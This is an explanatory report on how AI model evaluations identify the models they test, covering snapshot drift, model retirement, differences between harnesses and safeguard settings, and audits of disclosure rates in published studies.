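*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known study of changes between snapshots, compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which OpenAI offered side by side through its API. The self-disagreement rates of 2.8% and 7.0% come from a later version of the study.

In the first version of the paper, the researchers tested mathematics by asking the models 500 times whether a given number was prime and telling them to reason step by step. They also counted how often the models directly answered 100 sensitive questions that they were supposed to refuse, and how often their answers to 50 programming problems ran without editing.

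| | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on prime numbers | 97.6% | 2.4% | 7.4% | 86.8% |
| Sensitive questions answered | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| Code that ran unedited | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |

On a set of visual puzzles, by contrast, both models improved by about 2 points, and the two snapshots produced the same output for more than 90% of the puzzles.

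Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) argued in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the prime-number study had found a change in behaviour and no evidence of lost capability, although many readers took the result as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. They argued that a model acquires its capabilities mainly in its initial training, which is so expensive that developers don't repeat it for an existing model. Fine-tuning is cheaper and more frequent, and it affects which capabilities the model displays in response to a particular prompt.

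Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence was that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. They gave the same models 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime", while the June version almost always answered "composite". In most cases, neither version divided the number by its possible factors to check. The March version listed the possible factors and then answered that none of them worked.

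Narayanan and Kapoor had a similar objection to the programming result. The June version of GPT-4 had put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running as delivered, and Chen and colleagues had not checked whether it was otherwise correct. In an October 2023 summary, Narayanan and Kapoor added that users needed slightly different prompts to get the same capability from the newer version.

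In the revised version of the study, which mixed composite numbers in with the primes, GPT-4 scored 84% in March and 51% in June. The June score is about what a model would get by always answering "composite" if half the numbers were prime. The March score is harder to reconcile with the claim that the model was only guessing. The choice of composites may explain this discrepancy, because Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30. On a test that includes such numbers, a model can get some answers right just by recognizing even numbers, such as 4,512.

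On the broader Epoch Capabilities Index, the two GPT-4 snapshots are only 3.5 points apart, which also fits the view that behaviour changed much more than capability. Distinguishing behaviour from capability would not have helped someone trying to repeat the prime-number test. A team that got 97.6% from "GPT-4" in March and 2.4% from "GPT-4" in June would have had good reason to suspect an error in one of the experiments. If the team had known which snapshots were used, it could have run both and traced the difference to the update.

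The dispute also shows the value of identifying a model precisely. Chen and colleagues had named the snapshots and released their data, and OpenAI still offered the models, so their critics, Narayanan and Kapoor, could test the same models on new questions. They thanked Chen and colleagues for making the experiments so easy to reproduce. If the paper had compared "a leading chatbot in spring" with "a leading chatbot in summer", the critics could still have pointed out that all the numbers tested were prime, but they could not have shown how the models handled composite numbers.

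### Newer measurements of drift

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 API endpoints from ten providers for more than four months in 2025, looking for changes that the providers had not announced. Every hour they sent the letter "x" and requested one token in reply, along with the log probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to its most likely next tokens.

Their basic test compares a batch of replies from an earlier period with one from a later period. It calculates each token's average log probability in each batch, then averages the absolute differences between the batches across all tokens. To check whether the result could be due to chance, the researchers shuffle the replies between the two batches many times and recalculate it. If hardly any of the shuffles produce a difference as large as the real one, the endpoint has probably changed. For live monitoring,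 they compared successive 24-hour periods and set a much stricter threshold of at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average.

They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The rate differed a lot between providers. The host Fireworks had 2.2 per endpoint per year, while OpenAI had none on 19 endpoints. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. When a hosting company runs such a model, it controls the software, the hardware and the numerical precision, so the model may be less stable than users might expect.

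No outsider knows how many of these changes involved a new model, because the method cannot distinguish a new model from a change in the software that runs it. Fireworks and xAI did not reply to the researchers' questions. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The method detected no changes at the OpenAI endpoints tested, which is modest evidence that they were stable in 2025. This result does not cover OpenAI's other models or later periods.

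Two reports from 2026 describe failed attempts to repeat a test. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same alias, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Aliases are designed to be switched from one model to another, so a change of model is an obvious possible explanation.

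The other case is stranger because it involves a dated snapshot. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment in which gpt-4o-2024-08-06 evaluated an AI agent that adapted to its feedback. The authors' measure of coupling averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026. In June, with the same protocol and identifier, it was exactly zero in all eight runs. Chance can't plausibly explain the change, and the authors conclude that only a silent model update can.

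That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A new filter or a small change in the answer format could also produce a row of zeros if the researchers' software no longer read the answers correctly. Chauvin and colleagues detected no change in the same snapshot on OpenAI's API from June to December 2025, but their monitoring did not cover the following summer. The researchers did record the snapshot, so they can at least ask OpenAI a precise question.

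### When the model is withdrawn

An exact identifier helps researchers rerun a test only while the model is still available. In 2023 OpenAI withdrew Codex, an early model for writing computer code, from its API. Researchers who had published results for Codex could no longer rerun their tests in the ordinary way, even if they had recorded the exact version. Narayanan and Kapoor complained the same year that OpenAI kept its snapshots for only a few months, which made reproducible research difficult.

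A developer can also withdraw a model from one service and keep it in another. OpenAI planned to retire GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT on 14 October 2026 while keeping it in the API. Under that plan, researchers who had used the API could continue, but those who had used ChatGPT would lose the set-up they had tested, including the app's system prompt and tools.

Hosting companies also retire models on their own schedules. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its API on 20 April 2026, and Abraham and Bucknall report that Amazon's cloud service Bedrock listed it for another 143 days. Cohere's command-r-03-2024 had about eleven extra months on Bedrock. A second team can still repeat a test during this extra time if it knows the exact model and checks what the other host adds. For example, Microsoft's Azure applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API does not have.

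Once there is no way left to run the same model, the original team's saved answers become much more valuable. The trial guidelines use "reproducibility" to mean repeating the same analysis on the same data, which is narrower than running the same test on the same system. Other researchers can do this without the model if they have the prompts, answers, grades and code. They can also check whether a different but reasonable analysis leads to the same conclusion. But they can't ask the old model a follow-up question or find out whether a better prompt would have improved its score.

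A developer that withdraws a model from service but keeps the weights can in principle bring it back for an audit or to check a disputed result. Outside researchers would still need access to the model, and a faithful rerun of a product test would also require the old system prompt and safeguards. Replicate, another hosting company, keeps old versions available and labels each one with a content hash, a code calculated from its files. A researcher who recorded the hash can request the same version later.

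### Is there any point in naming a closed model?

One might object that naming the model adds little when the developer keeps the weights secret. Outsiders can't inspect the model or be certain that it was the one that answered, and they may lose access to it within a few years.

Even with these limits, most uses of a model's name don't require looking inside the model. If the first pharmacology team had named its snapshot, the second team could have used the same one, if it was still on sale. It could then have changed only the prompt, or kept the old prompt and tested a newer snapshot, to see which change moved the score. Even if the snapshot had been retired, the second team could have looked up its results on other tests and judged whether 70% was surprising.

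A provider can change a model without changing its name. A researcher who repeats a test through a closed API is therefore testing whatever the provider is serving that day. If the result differs, the researcher may have to ask the provider why.

Researchers who have the weights can settle more of these questions themselves. They can confirm that the file has not changed, keep it after the developer stops supporting the model, examine the model's internal calculations and choose the system prompt. They can also control the hardware and the batching, and Chauvin and colleagues cite work on software that makes a model's output independent of the other requests in its batch. Open weights give these advantages only to people who run the model on machines they control. A team that sends its questions to a hosting company must still rely on the model's name, and nearly all of the suspected changes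 in the 2025 monitoring occurred at such companies.

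## How do comparisons between models depend on disclosure?

Most people who read an evaluation compare its score with other scores, rather than rerunning it, to find out which model is stronger or how fast models are improving. To make these comparisons, they need facts about the model that the evaluation often leaves out, which they find by looking up the model's identifier.

Readers who know a model's exact identifier can look up its release date, its tier, its results on other tests and whether its weights can be downloaded. For many models, they can also find outside researchers' estimates of training compute, the amount of calculation used in training, which is a rough guide to capability. They can check whether the model has a reasoning mode and which safeguards the public version carries, but only the evaluator can say whether these were on during the test.

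Readers can turn separate scores into a trend if they know when each model was released. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates the length of cybersecurity tasks, measured by how long they take a human expert, that models can complete 80% of the time. In February 2026 AISI fitted a curve to the strongest models at each date and found that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Leaving out any one model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Omitting one of many dated models therefore need not change such a trend much, but nobody could have fitted it to models called Red and Purple without knowing their release dates.

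Researchers also need models' names to pool results from different tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines whether Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was as large an advance in cybersecurity as the company claimed. It combines about fifteen benchmarks into a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for that field. The method estimates how hard the tests are relative to each other from the scores of models that have taken more than one. A result for "Model A" is of little use because nobody can tell which results on other tests belong to the same model.

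Epoch AI needed the test settings as well. When OpenAI changed the set-up of one of its tests, Epoch AI treated the old and new results as separate benchmarks. It also asked the testing company Irregular to confirm that scores in different developers' reports were comparable. On the combined scale, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

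### A forecast that depends on one name

Suppose a 2023 study reports that "ChatGPT" answered 40% of the questions on some test correctly. A later study gives the same test to GPT-5, which gets 70%. A reader wants to know when models will reach 95%. (The test and both scores are invented, but the ECI values below are real.)

Percentages can't rise in a straight line forever, so the reader converts them to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Under the formula behind the ECI, log-odds do rise in a straight line with capability. The three scores become:

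- 40%: ln(0.40 / 0.60) = −0.405
- 70%: ln(0.70 / 0.30) = 0.847
- 95%: ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.944

The log-odds rose by 1.253 between the two studies and must rise by another 2.097 to reach 95%. If the log-odds rise linearly with ECI, the remaining distance in ECI points is 2.097 / 1.253 = 1.674 times the distance between the two models.

In 2023, "ChatGPT" could mean GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, so the gap between "ChatGPT" and GPT-5 depends on which model was tested. GPT-5 scores 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI puts the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 at 125.8. The June 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo is 12.63 points lower in the data that Gringras and Salahshoor used for their audit.

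| | If "ChatGPT" was GPT-4 | If it was GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| ECI of the first model | 125.8 | 113.17 |
| Distance to GPT-5 | 24.2 | 36.83 |
| Further distance to 95% (× 1.674) | 40.5 | 61.7 |
| Years, at 15 points a year | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| Date, counting from August 2025 | Spring 2028 | Autumn 2029 |

If the first model was weaker, the same gain of 30 percentage points took more progress in general capability, so the forecast is later. Without the first model's name, the forecast is uncertain by 1.4 years.

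Both dates rest on strong assumptions. The two studies must have used comparable prompts and settings, and success on this test must track general capability. The frontier must keep advancing at 15 points a year, roughly the rate Epoch AI has estimated since 2024. A perfect score must be possible, which it isn't if some of the official answers are wrong. Both models must have run near their best. According to Gringras and Salahshoor, the index takes each model's highest score on a benchmark across settings, so 150 is too high for a GPT-5 that ran with little reasoning. A straight line fits any two points perfectly, so these data can't show whether the line is right.

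If each study had its own 200 questions, sampling error would also add a margin of about 1.2 years on either side of the 2.7. With 2,000 questions each, that margin would shrink to about 0.4 years, but the 1.4 years that come from not knowing which model was tested would remain.

A reader who guessed the wrong model might not discover the mistake for some time. A model 15 points above GPT-5 should score about 84% if the model originally tested was GPT-4 and about 80% if it was GPT-3.5 Turbo. A 200-question test could easily be too small to distinguish these two scores.

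### One name, two checkpoints

The name "ChatGPT" is too vague for this kind of calculation. Even the more specific "Claude Mythos Preview" is ambiguous, because AISI has published results for two different checkpoints under that name.

One of AISI's tests, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. No model had finished before, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

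Twice as many successes sounds like a clear improvement, but with so few attempts it could be chance. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, starts from the total of 9 successes in 20 attempts. If the two checkpoints were equally good, any 9 of the 20 attempts would be as likely as any other to be the successful ones. The probability that exactly 3 of them would fall to the older checkpoint is

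C(10,3) × C(10,6) / C(20,9) = 120 × 210 / 167,960 = 0.15

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. Adding the splits that favour the newer checkpoint even more gives 0.185, and counting equally uneven splits in the other direction doubles this to a p-value of 0.37. Two equally good checkpoints would produce a gap of this size or larger more than a third of the time.

The newer checkpoint also finished AISI's other simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, while the older one never did. If the older checkpoint also had ten attempts, the p-value is 0.21 for that network and about 0.07 for both networks together. AISI may well be right that later versions of the same model can change AISI's estimates of what frontier models can do, but the results on these two networks are suggestive and not enough to establish it.

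Epoch AI distinguishes an "early" version of Mythos Preview from a much stronger "April" version, and found on other benchmarks that the early one was very close to GPT-5.5 in cybersecurity. On The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10 attempts, as many as the older Mythos Preview checkpoint. Epoch AI concluded that people who had argued Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 weren't necessarily wrong, because they were talking about the early version.

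Publication dates don't help much in telling the two versions apart. The version Epoch AI calls "April" is the one Anthropic gave its partners on 7 April, but AISI published its results for that version in May. AISI's April results are for the older checkpoint, so a reader who matched versions to results by month would swap the two.

### One model, two harnesses

Scores may not be comparable if the test conditions differ, even when reports name the exact model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 on the day of its launch, depending on the harness. ARC Prize also published the model's scores at every level of reasoning effort.

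| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores differ in effort as well as harness, since 62.7% came from maximum effort and 99.9% from high effort. Changing the harness adds 36 points at maximum effort, 45 at high effort, and 80 at low effort.

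The effect of reasoning effort depends just as much on the harness. In the standard harness, scores range from 17.5% to 62.7%, and Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. In the Provider Adapter, scores stay between 96.7% and 99.9%, partly because a model close to 100% has little room to improve. The adapter may also reduce the effect by preserving reasoning between requests, so the model doesn't have to work out each game afresh. Any claim about how much reasoning effort helps Astra on this benchmark therefore needs to specify the harness.

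ARC Prize uses its standard harness to compare models from different developers through the same minimal interface. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model performs with the features its developer designed for it. A buyer who plans to use those features may care more about the adapter's score. ARC Prize now reports the two scores separately and labels each result with the harness used.

In July, OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% by retaining the model's reasoning and condensing long conversations. The official harness had discarded that reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. With the changes, the model also produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI reported the two changes together, so a reader can't tell how much each one contributed. An independent test of each change would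 be useful, because OpenAI was testing its own model and recommends that others adopt these settings.

The effect extends beyond OpenAI's models. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia.

### Safeguards on and safeguards off

Evaluators sometimes switch safeguards off to learn what a model can do without them. In AISI's supply-chain test, described earlier, for example, Astra's result of 29.2%, compared with Sol's 6.3%, came from a pre-release version with OpenAI's cybersecurity classifiers off.

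The 29.2% was measured on a pre-release model with its classifiers off, so it isn't an estimate for the public product. Some of those attacks might have failed with the classifiers on, and the released weights may differ from the pre-release ones. Readers comparing the result with Sol's also need to know whether Sol's classifiers were off. If they were on, they may account for part of the 23-point gap.

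A mismatch in test conditions can create false progress. Suppose a model can do 60% of the tasks on a test, and a filter blocks one task in five, regardless of difficulty. Its measured score is 0.8 × 60% = 48%. If evaluators test an equally capable model the next year with the filter off, they get 60% and may report a gain of 12 points. If the filter had instead been off for the first test and on for the second, it could have hidden a real gain of about 12 points.

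McCaslin and colleagues discuss a related problem in developers' reports. Testing a model only with its safeguards on may make it look less dangerous than it will be once users get around them. In their standard, McCaslin and colleagues also ask for results under other test conditions.

The 5.1-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is close to a controlled measurement of how much safeguards lower the score. The effect could be much larger on a test made up mostly of requests that the safeguards are meant to stop.

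### When several things change at once

Two possible causes are confounded when they change together, so the data can't show which one produced the result. The press compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, a gap of 92.1 points, but both the model and the harness had changed. In the standard harness, Astra scores 54.9 points higher than Sol, and changing Astra's harness adds the other 37.2, so it seems natural to credit the new model with 54.9 points and the harness with the rest.

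That split depends on the order of the changes. One could instead give Sol the better harness first and then replace Sol with Astra. On the public games, OpenAI's two settings added 25 points to Sol's score, so the harness might well account for a smaller share in that order. A full answer requires testing all four combinations of model and harness on the same games.

Gringras and Salahshoor ran into the same difficulty when they tried to illustrate how much performance a study can lose through cheap testing. They started from a published score of 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems. They then multiplied this score by the share the model keeps under each of nine downgrades, such as removing reasoning or using a simpler harness. The result was 9.9%, about 12% of the original score. For four of the downgrades, however, the public data also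 involved a change of model.

| Downgrade | Share of score kept | Change of model in the same step |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.90 | Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Opus 4 |
| Tier | 0.88 | Claude Opus 4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Harness | 0.53 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Tools | 0.69 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4o |

The simpler harness appears to cut the score nearly in half, but it was run with an older model, so the harness alone probably had a smaller effect. Gringras and Salahshoor disclose all of this and present the calculation only as an illustration. Multiplying the shares also assumes that the factors act independently, and the Astra results show how badly that assumption can fail. Gringras and Salahshoor say that no other benchmark has enough public information for a more complete breakdown, which suggests that evaluators seldom publish tests that vary one factor at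 a time.

Some comparisons change one test setting at a time. ARC Prize's scores for Astra can be used to compare effort levels within the same harness, or harnesses at the same effort level. AISI varied the number of tokens a model may use. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, GPT-5.5 solved five of AISI's six longest cybersecurity tasks on every attempt. When AISI removed the limit, the model solved the sixth on every attempt too. A reader who saw only the limited runs might have attributed the weaker result on that task to a lack of skill.

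AISI keeps the 2.5-million-token limit and a simple harness for its trend, although it says both understate what models can do. This ensures that a difference between two models can't come from a bigger budget or better tools. But a fixed setting can introduce its own bias. AISI finds that recent models benefit more than older ones from extra tokens, so a low limit may hide some of the progress.

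Budgets also vary within AISI's results for The Last Ones. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet could use at most 10 million tokens, while Mythos Preview could use 100 million. Comparing the final averages would mix the effect of the model with the effect of the budget. AISI avoids this by plotting steps completed against tokens spent, so readers can compare the models at 10 million tokens. Epoch AI used only the 100-million-token runs for its index, except for GPT-4o, which had stopped improving well before its limit.

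### Are coded models enough if the evaluator describes them?

An evaluator who wants to keep a model anonymous could still publish its attributes, for example by writing, "Model A has closed weights and no reasoning mode, came out in the first half of 2023, and was its developer's strongest model. We tested it through the API with its usual safeguards." This would tell readers far more than RAND's "LLM A" or AISI's colour labels did, and readers could still make many comparisons between models.

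| Comparison | Code only | Code with date, tier and settings | Exact name and settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A with Model B in the same study | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open with closed models in the same study | No | Yes, if the evaluator says which are open | Yes |
| Scores over time | No | Roughly | Yes |
| Model A here with Model A in another study | No | No | Yes |
| Pooled results that count each model once | No | No | Yes |

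Comparisons within a study need the least disclosure, because the evaluator can hold the questions, prompts and harness fixed. Readers could see that LLM A refused more often than LLM B in RAND's study, and that Green did worse than Purple on software tasks in AISI's. If an evaluator runs Model A with and without its reasoning mode, readers can learn how the mode affects that model's results without knowing the model's name.

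Release dates alone are not enough to establish a trend in capability. The GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshot in the worked example is three months newer than the GPT-4 snapshot but scores 12.63 points lower. Stating each model's tier would keep readers from mistaking that gap for a trend. However, tiers don't match between developers, and one company's small model may be stronger than another's large one. The two Mythos Preview checkpoints would also have nearly the same description if reports gave only date and tier.

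The most useful attribute to disclose for the worked forecast would be the model's ECI. If the evaluator of the 2023 study had withheld the model's name but given its ECI to within 2 points, the forecast would have shifted by less than three months in either direction. Readers could then have ruled out one of the two dates without knowing which model was tested.

Evaluators could also run two named models on the same test as an anonymous one and use the scores to estimate its ECI. For example, if GPT-4 scored 40%, GPT-5 scored 70% and the anonymous Model A scored 55%, Model A's result would be 48.4% of the way from GPT-4's to GPT-5's in log-odds. Linear interpolation between GPT-4's ECI of 125.8 and GPT-5's of 150.0 would then give Model A an ECI of about 137.5. The estimate would be rough because it rests on one test, but readers could use it to compare Model A with other models that have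 an ECI.

Even with a description, readers can't look up how Model A did elsewhere. A date and a tier would not have told RAND's readers how LLM A scored on ordinary biology questions, which they needed to know to interpret its refusals. If two studies both test "a large closed model from early 2023", someone pooling their results can't tell whether the results cover one model or two. Readers also can't check the description, or correct it if the developer later discloses that the model was an unusual checkpoint.

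Adding detail reduces these problems, but it also makes the model easier to recognise. Few companies release large models, so an exact release date, a tier and a list of settings may leave only one or two candidates. A range of ECI values reveals less, although it could still identify the model in a month with few strong releases.

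## How often do published studies identify the model they tested?

Almost every published test of a language model names a product or model family, but far fewer give enough detail for a reader to work out which system was tested. The proportion that do depends on what counts as identification. In audits published since 2024, it ranges from 97% for stating a version in leading medical journals to about 1% for stating every setting that applied.

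### How the largest audit works

The largest audit is a preprint that Gringras and Salahshoor posted in May 2026 and revised in September. They searched OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly work, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that mention language models or a well-known name such as ChatGPT or Claude. The search returned 112,303 records. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, then screened the titles and abstracts for papers that test at least one named language model on an applied task and report a numerical result. This left 18,574 papers, about a third of them in medicine.

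For each paper, DeepSeek's model also extracted the models tested, any settings the abstract mentions, and whether the conclusion is about the tested model or about AI in general. Papers usually report settings in the methods section, so abstracts alone would understate how often they are reported. For the 4,766 papers whose full text software could read, about a quarter of the total, DeepSeek's model also searched that text for the test date and the settings. Its instructions were not to substitute another date for the test date, such as the paper's submission date or the tested model's release date.

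To check the extraction, the two authors independently coded a sample of 450 papers. A language model working under Gringras's direction settled their disagreements.

This collection includes only papers that name a model, so its disclosure rates provide no estimate of how many studies leave the model unnamed.

### What the papers disclose

| What the paper states | Where | Share of papers | Papers checked |
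|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mode on or off | Full text | 21.2% | 524 |
| Test date | Full text | 18.4% | 4,757 |
| Reasoning mode on or off | Abstract | 2.2% | 1,044 |
| Every setting that applies | Full text | 1.18% | 3,052 |

The reasoning rows cover only papers whose model has a reasoning mode. Of the individual settings, full texts most often describe the prompting strategy (71.9%) and least often say whether the model had tools (5.6%).

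Some of these omissions matter more than others. A paper that never mentions tools probably tested the model without them, at least if the researchers used an API. An unstated reasoning mode is harder to guess, and the mode can more than double a model's score. A missing test date matters most when the paper gives only an alias or a product name, because the date is then the reader's best clue to which snapshot was tested.

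Medical papers state the test date more often than programming papers (28% against 5%). Overall, 18.4% of the papers with readable full text state it, with no clear change from year to year. Medicine makes up half of those papers but only a third of the whole collection, so reweighting by field would lower the overall rate to roughly 15%.

The share of papers that disclose every applicable setting rose from 0.60% in 2023 to 3.00% in 2026. None of the 705 education papers or 84 law papers did so. The measure is strict, because a single omission or extraction error fails a paper. But even if DeepSeek's model had missed a fifth of the fully reported papers, the true rate would be only about 1.5%.

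The published figures for human agreement don't cover the test date or the settings, so these rates depend on a language model's reading of the papers. Ko and colleagues (2026), whom Gringras and Salahshoor cite, found that GPT-4o and o1 extracted comparable facts from medical papers with 85.9% to 100% accuracy, which offers some reassurance.

The humans did check how abstracts frame their conclusions. DeepSeek's model labelled about 42% of abstracts as drawing a conclusion about AI as a class, for example that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis". Compared with the human labels, it caught about 75.5% of such abstracts (its sensitivity) and correctly passed over about 95.5% of the others (its specificity). A standard correction for these two error rates is

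true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

which gives (0.42 + 0.955 − 1) / (0.755 + 0.955 − 1) = 0.53. Gringras and Salahshoor apply a more elaborate correction paper by paper and arrive at 52.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 47.3% to 57.9%. If they take one or the other coder's labels as the standard, the estimate becomes 50.2% or 58.6%.

A conclusion about AI in general is sometimes reasonable. A study of ten leading models supports such a conclusion much better than a study of a single weak model, but the audit gives both studies the same label. Still, someone who reads only the abstract can't tell them apart unless it lists the models.

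### What the name "ChatGPT" costs a later reader

Gringras and Salahshoor also use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to measure how far the strongest model in each paper trailed the strongest public model on the test date. Across 12,668 papers, the median gap is 10.45 points, a little over half the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

To calculate this, they had to decide which model "ChatGPT" meant when an author gave no version. They committed to the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo before the analysis and tried three alternatives afterwards.

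| Treatment of "ChatGPT" without a version | Median gap, all papers |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10.45 |
| Depends on the date, and on whether the paper mentions the paid Plus plan | 9.01 |
| Leave these papers out | 7.49 |
| The best model in ChatGPT at the time | 2.21 |

The first and last rows differ by 8.2 points, slightly more than the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. This difference must come from the papers whose main model counts as GPT-3.5 or older, with or without a stated version. They make up about a fifth of the papers that could be matched to a known model. For the other four-fifths, the gap is the same in every row.

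For a single paper, the name "ChatGPT" can create more uncertainty. In 2023 it could mean either GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 Turbo, which were 12.63 points apart, and the uncertainty has grown since. Among papers from 2025 and 2026, 995 are classified as tests of GPT-3.5 or an older model, but only 207 of them name GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. Most of the others use only the name "ChatGPT". The 995 papers have a median gap of about 29 points, but much of that may be an artefact of the name, since ChatGPT had moved to newer models by then.

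The reading by date, which changes at the launch of GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, is probably the most realistic of the four. It lowers the median by only 1.4 points. The figure of 2.21 holds only if every researcher used the strongest model available, which is unlikely for studies run on free accounts, so it works better as a lower limit than as an estimate.

"GPT-4" is also an imprecise name, because OpenAI sold several later versions under it. When a paper's full text says only "GPT-4", the audit records the original release as the model tested. The search also missed an estimated 40% of the relevant papers in two large subject areas, and a sample of the missed papers used "ChatGPT" more often and "GPT-4" less often than the papers it found. The literature as a whole is probably somewhat vaguer, then, than the audited part.

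When a study names its model vaguely, readers also can't tell whether the model could have seen the test in advance. Gringras and Salahshoor describe an earlier audit by Balloccu and colleagues (2024) of 255 studies that used ChatGPT, which found that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million benchmark samples to the models within a year. If a developer trains a later model on these samples, that model's score on the same benchmark may partly reflect memorization. A reader who knows the model snapshot and the test date can at least check whether the test came before or after the exposure.

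### How much weight can the gap bear?

The size of the gap depends heavily on the test date assumed when a paper doesn't give one. Gringras and Salahshoor assume that the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that is later. If they assume no delay, the median gap rises to 14.84 points, because stronger rivals had appeared by the time of publication. If they assume a one-year delay, it falls to 3.83 points.

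Among the 746 papers that state their test dates, the median gap is only 3.52 points. The 180-day rule may exaggerate the gap, or researchers who record the date may be more careful in general and choose newer models. Applying the rule to those 746 papers and comparing the result with 3.52 would show how much of the difference comes from the rule.

The authors also had trouble agreeing on which model a paper mainly tested. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the matches that chance would produce:

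κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two coders picked the same model in 72.3% of 177 papers. Chance would give about 13%, so κ = 0.681. Their registered plan required them to stop and revise the procedure if κ fell below 0.80. They continued because the check they ran at the time measured agreement on an easier question, whether the paper named any model at all, and returned 0.896. They also continued after a separate check, on three language models' answers, reached 79.2% exact agreement against a minimum of 80%.

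They disclose all this, and they now always pick the model with the highest ECI in the paper's list as the main model. This makes the choice consistent but doesn't show that it is right. If they instead use the listed model that trails furthest, the median gap rises from 10.45 to 14.01, so the disagreement probably doesn't account for the gap.

The gap is positive under every assumption the authors tried, but they concede that a positive result was close to guaranteed, because a study can match the best available model but can hardly beat it. Only the size of the gap is informative, and it ranges from about 2 points to about 15 depending on what is assumed about the two facts that papers most often leave out, the test date and the version behind "ChatGPT". The disclosure rates don't depend on either assumption and are the more reliable part of the audit.

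### Why leading medical journals look so much better

Ko and colleagues (2025) audited 159 papers on medical uses of language models in the top tenth of journals, published between November 2022 and June 2024. They scored them against MI-CLEAR-LLM, a reporting checklist for medical studies. Gringras and Salahshoor give these results:

| Item reported | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Model version | 96.9% |
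| Cutoff date of the training data | 54.1% |
| Date of the queries | 50.9% |
| Exact prompt | 49.1% |
| How the study handled randomness | 15.1% |
| Whether the model had web access | 6.3% |

The larger audit has no published rate for stating the version, so the 96.9% can't be compared with it. How to interpret that figure depends largely on what Ko and colleagues counted as a version. Gringras and Salahshoor call the item easy to satisfy but don't give the criterion. Most likely, "GPT-4" was enough. Most chatbot apps don't disclose their dated snapshots, so a 96.9% rate for exact identifiers would be very surprising in a literature that relies so much on ChatGPT. If "GPT-4" was enough, nearly all of these papers reached the third degree of precision in the pharmacology example, and an unknown number reached the fourth.

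A loose version name can still be useful together with a date. The two percentages imply that between 47.8% and 50.9% of the papers gave both. About half of the studies in leading medical journals therefore omitted at least one of the two facts readers would need to narrow "GPT-4" down to a snapshot.

The two audits can be compared directly on how many papers state the date. In Ko's audit 50.9% did, compared with 18.4% in the larger collection. The gap is smaller among medical papers alone, at 50.9% against 28%. Stricter editors and reviewers at leading journals may explain some of the remaining difference, but the audits also cover different years and used different methods to find the date.

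### A third count, from abstracts

*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026), a preprint from September 2026, counts medical papers by yet another rule. It covers 11,628 records from January 2023 to June 2026 in PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, and uses software to find fixed text patterns in their titles and abstracts. Of the records that name a model family, 67.8% also give a version, an access date, a sampling setting or something equivalent. The share rose from 38.4% in 2023 to 73.5% in 2026.

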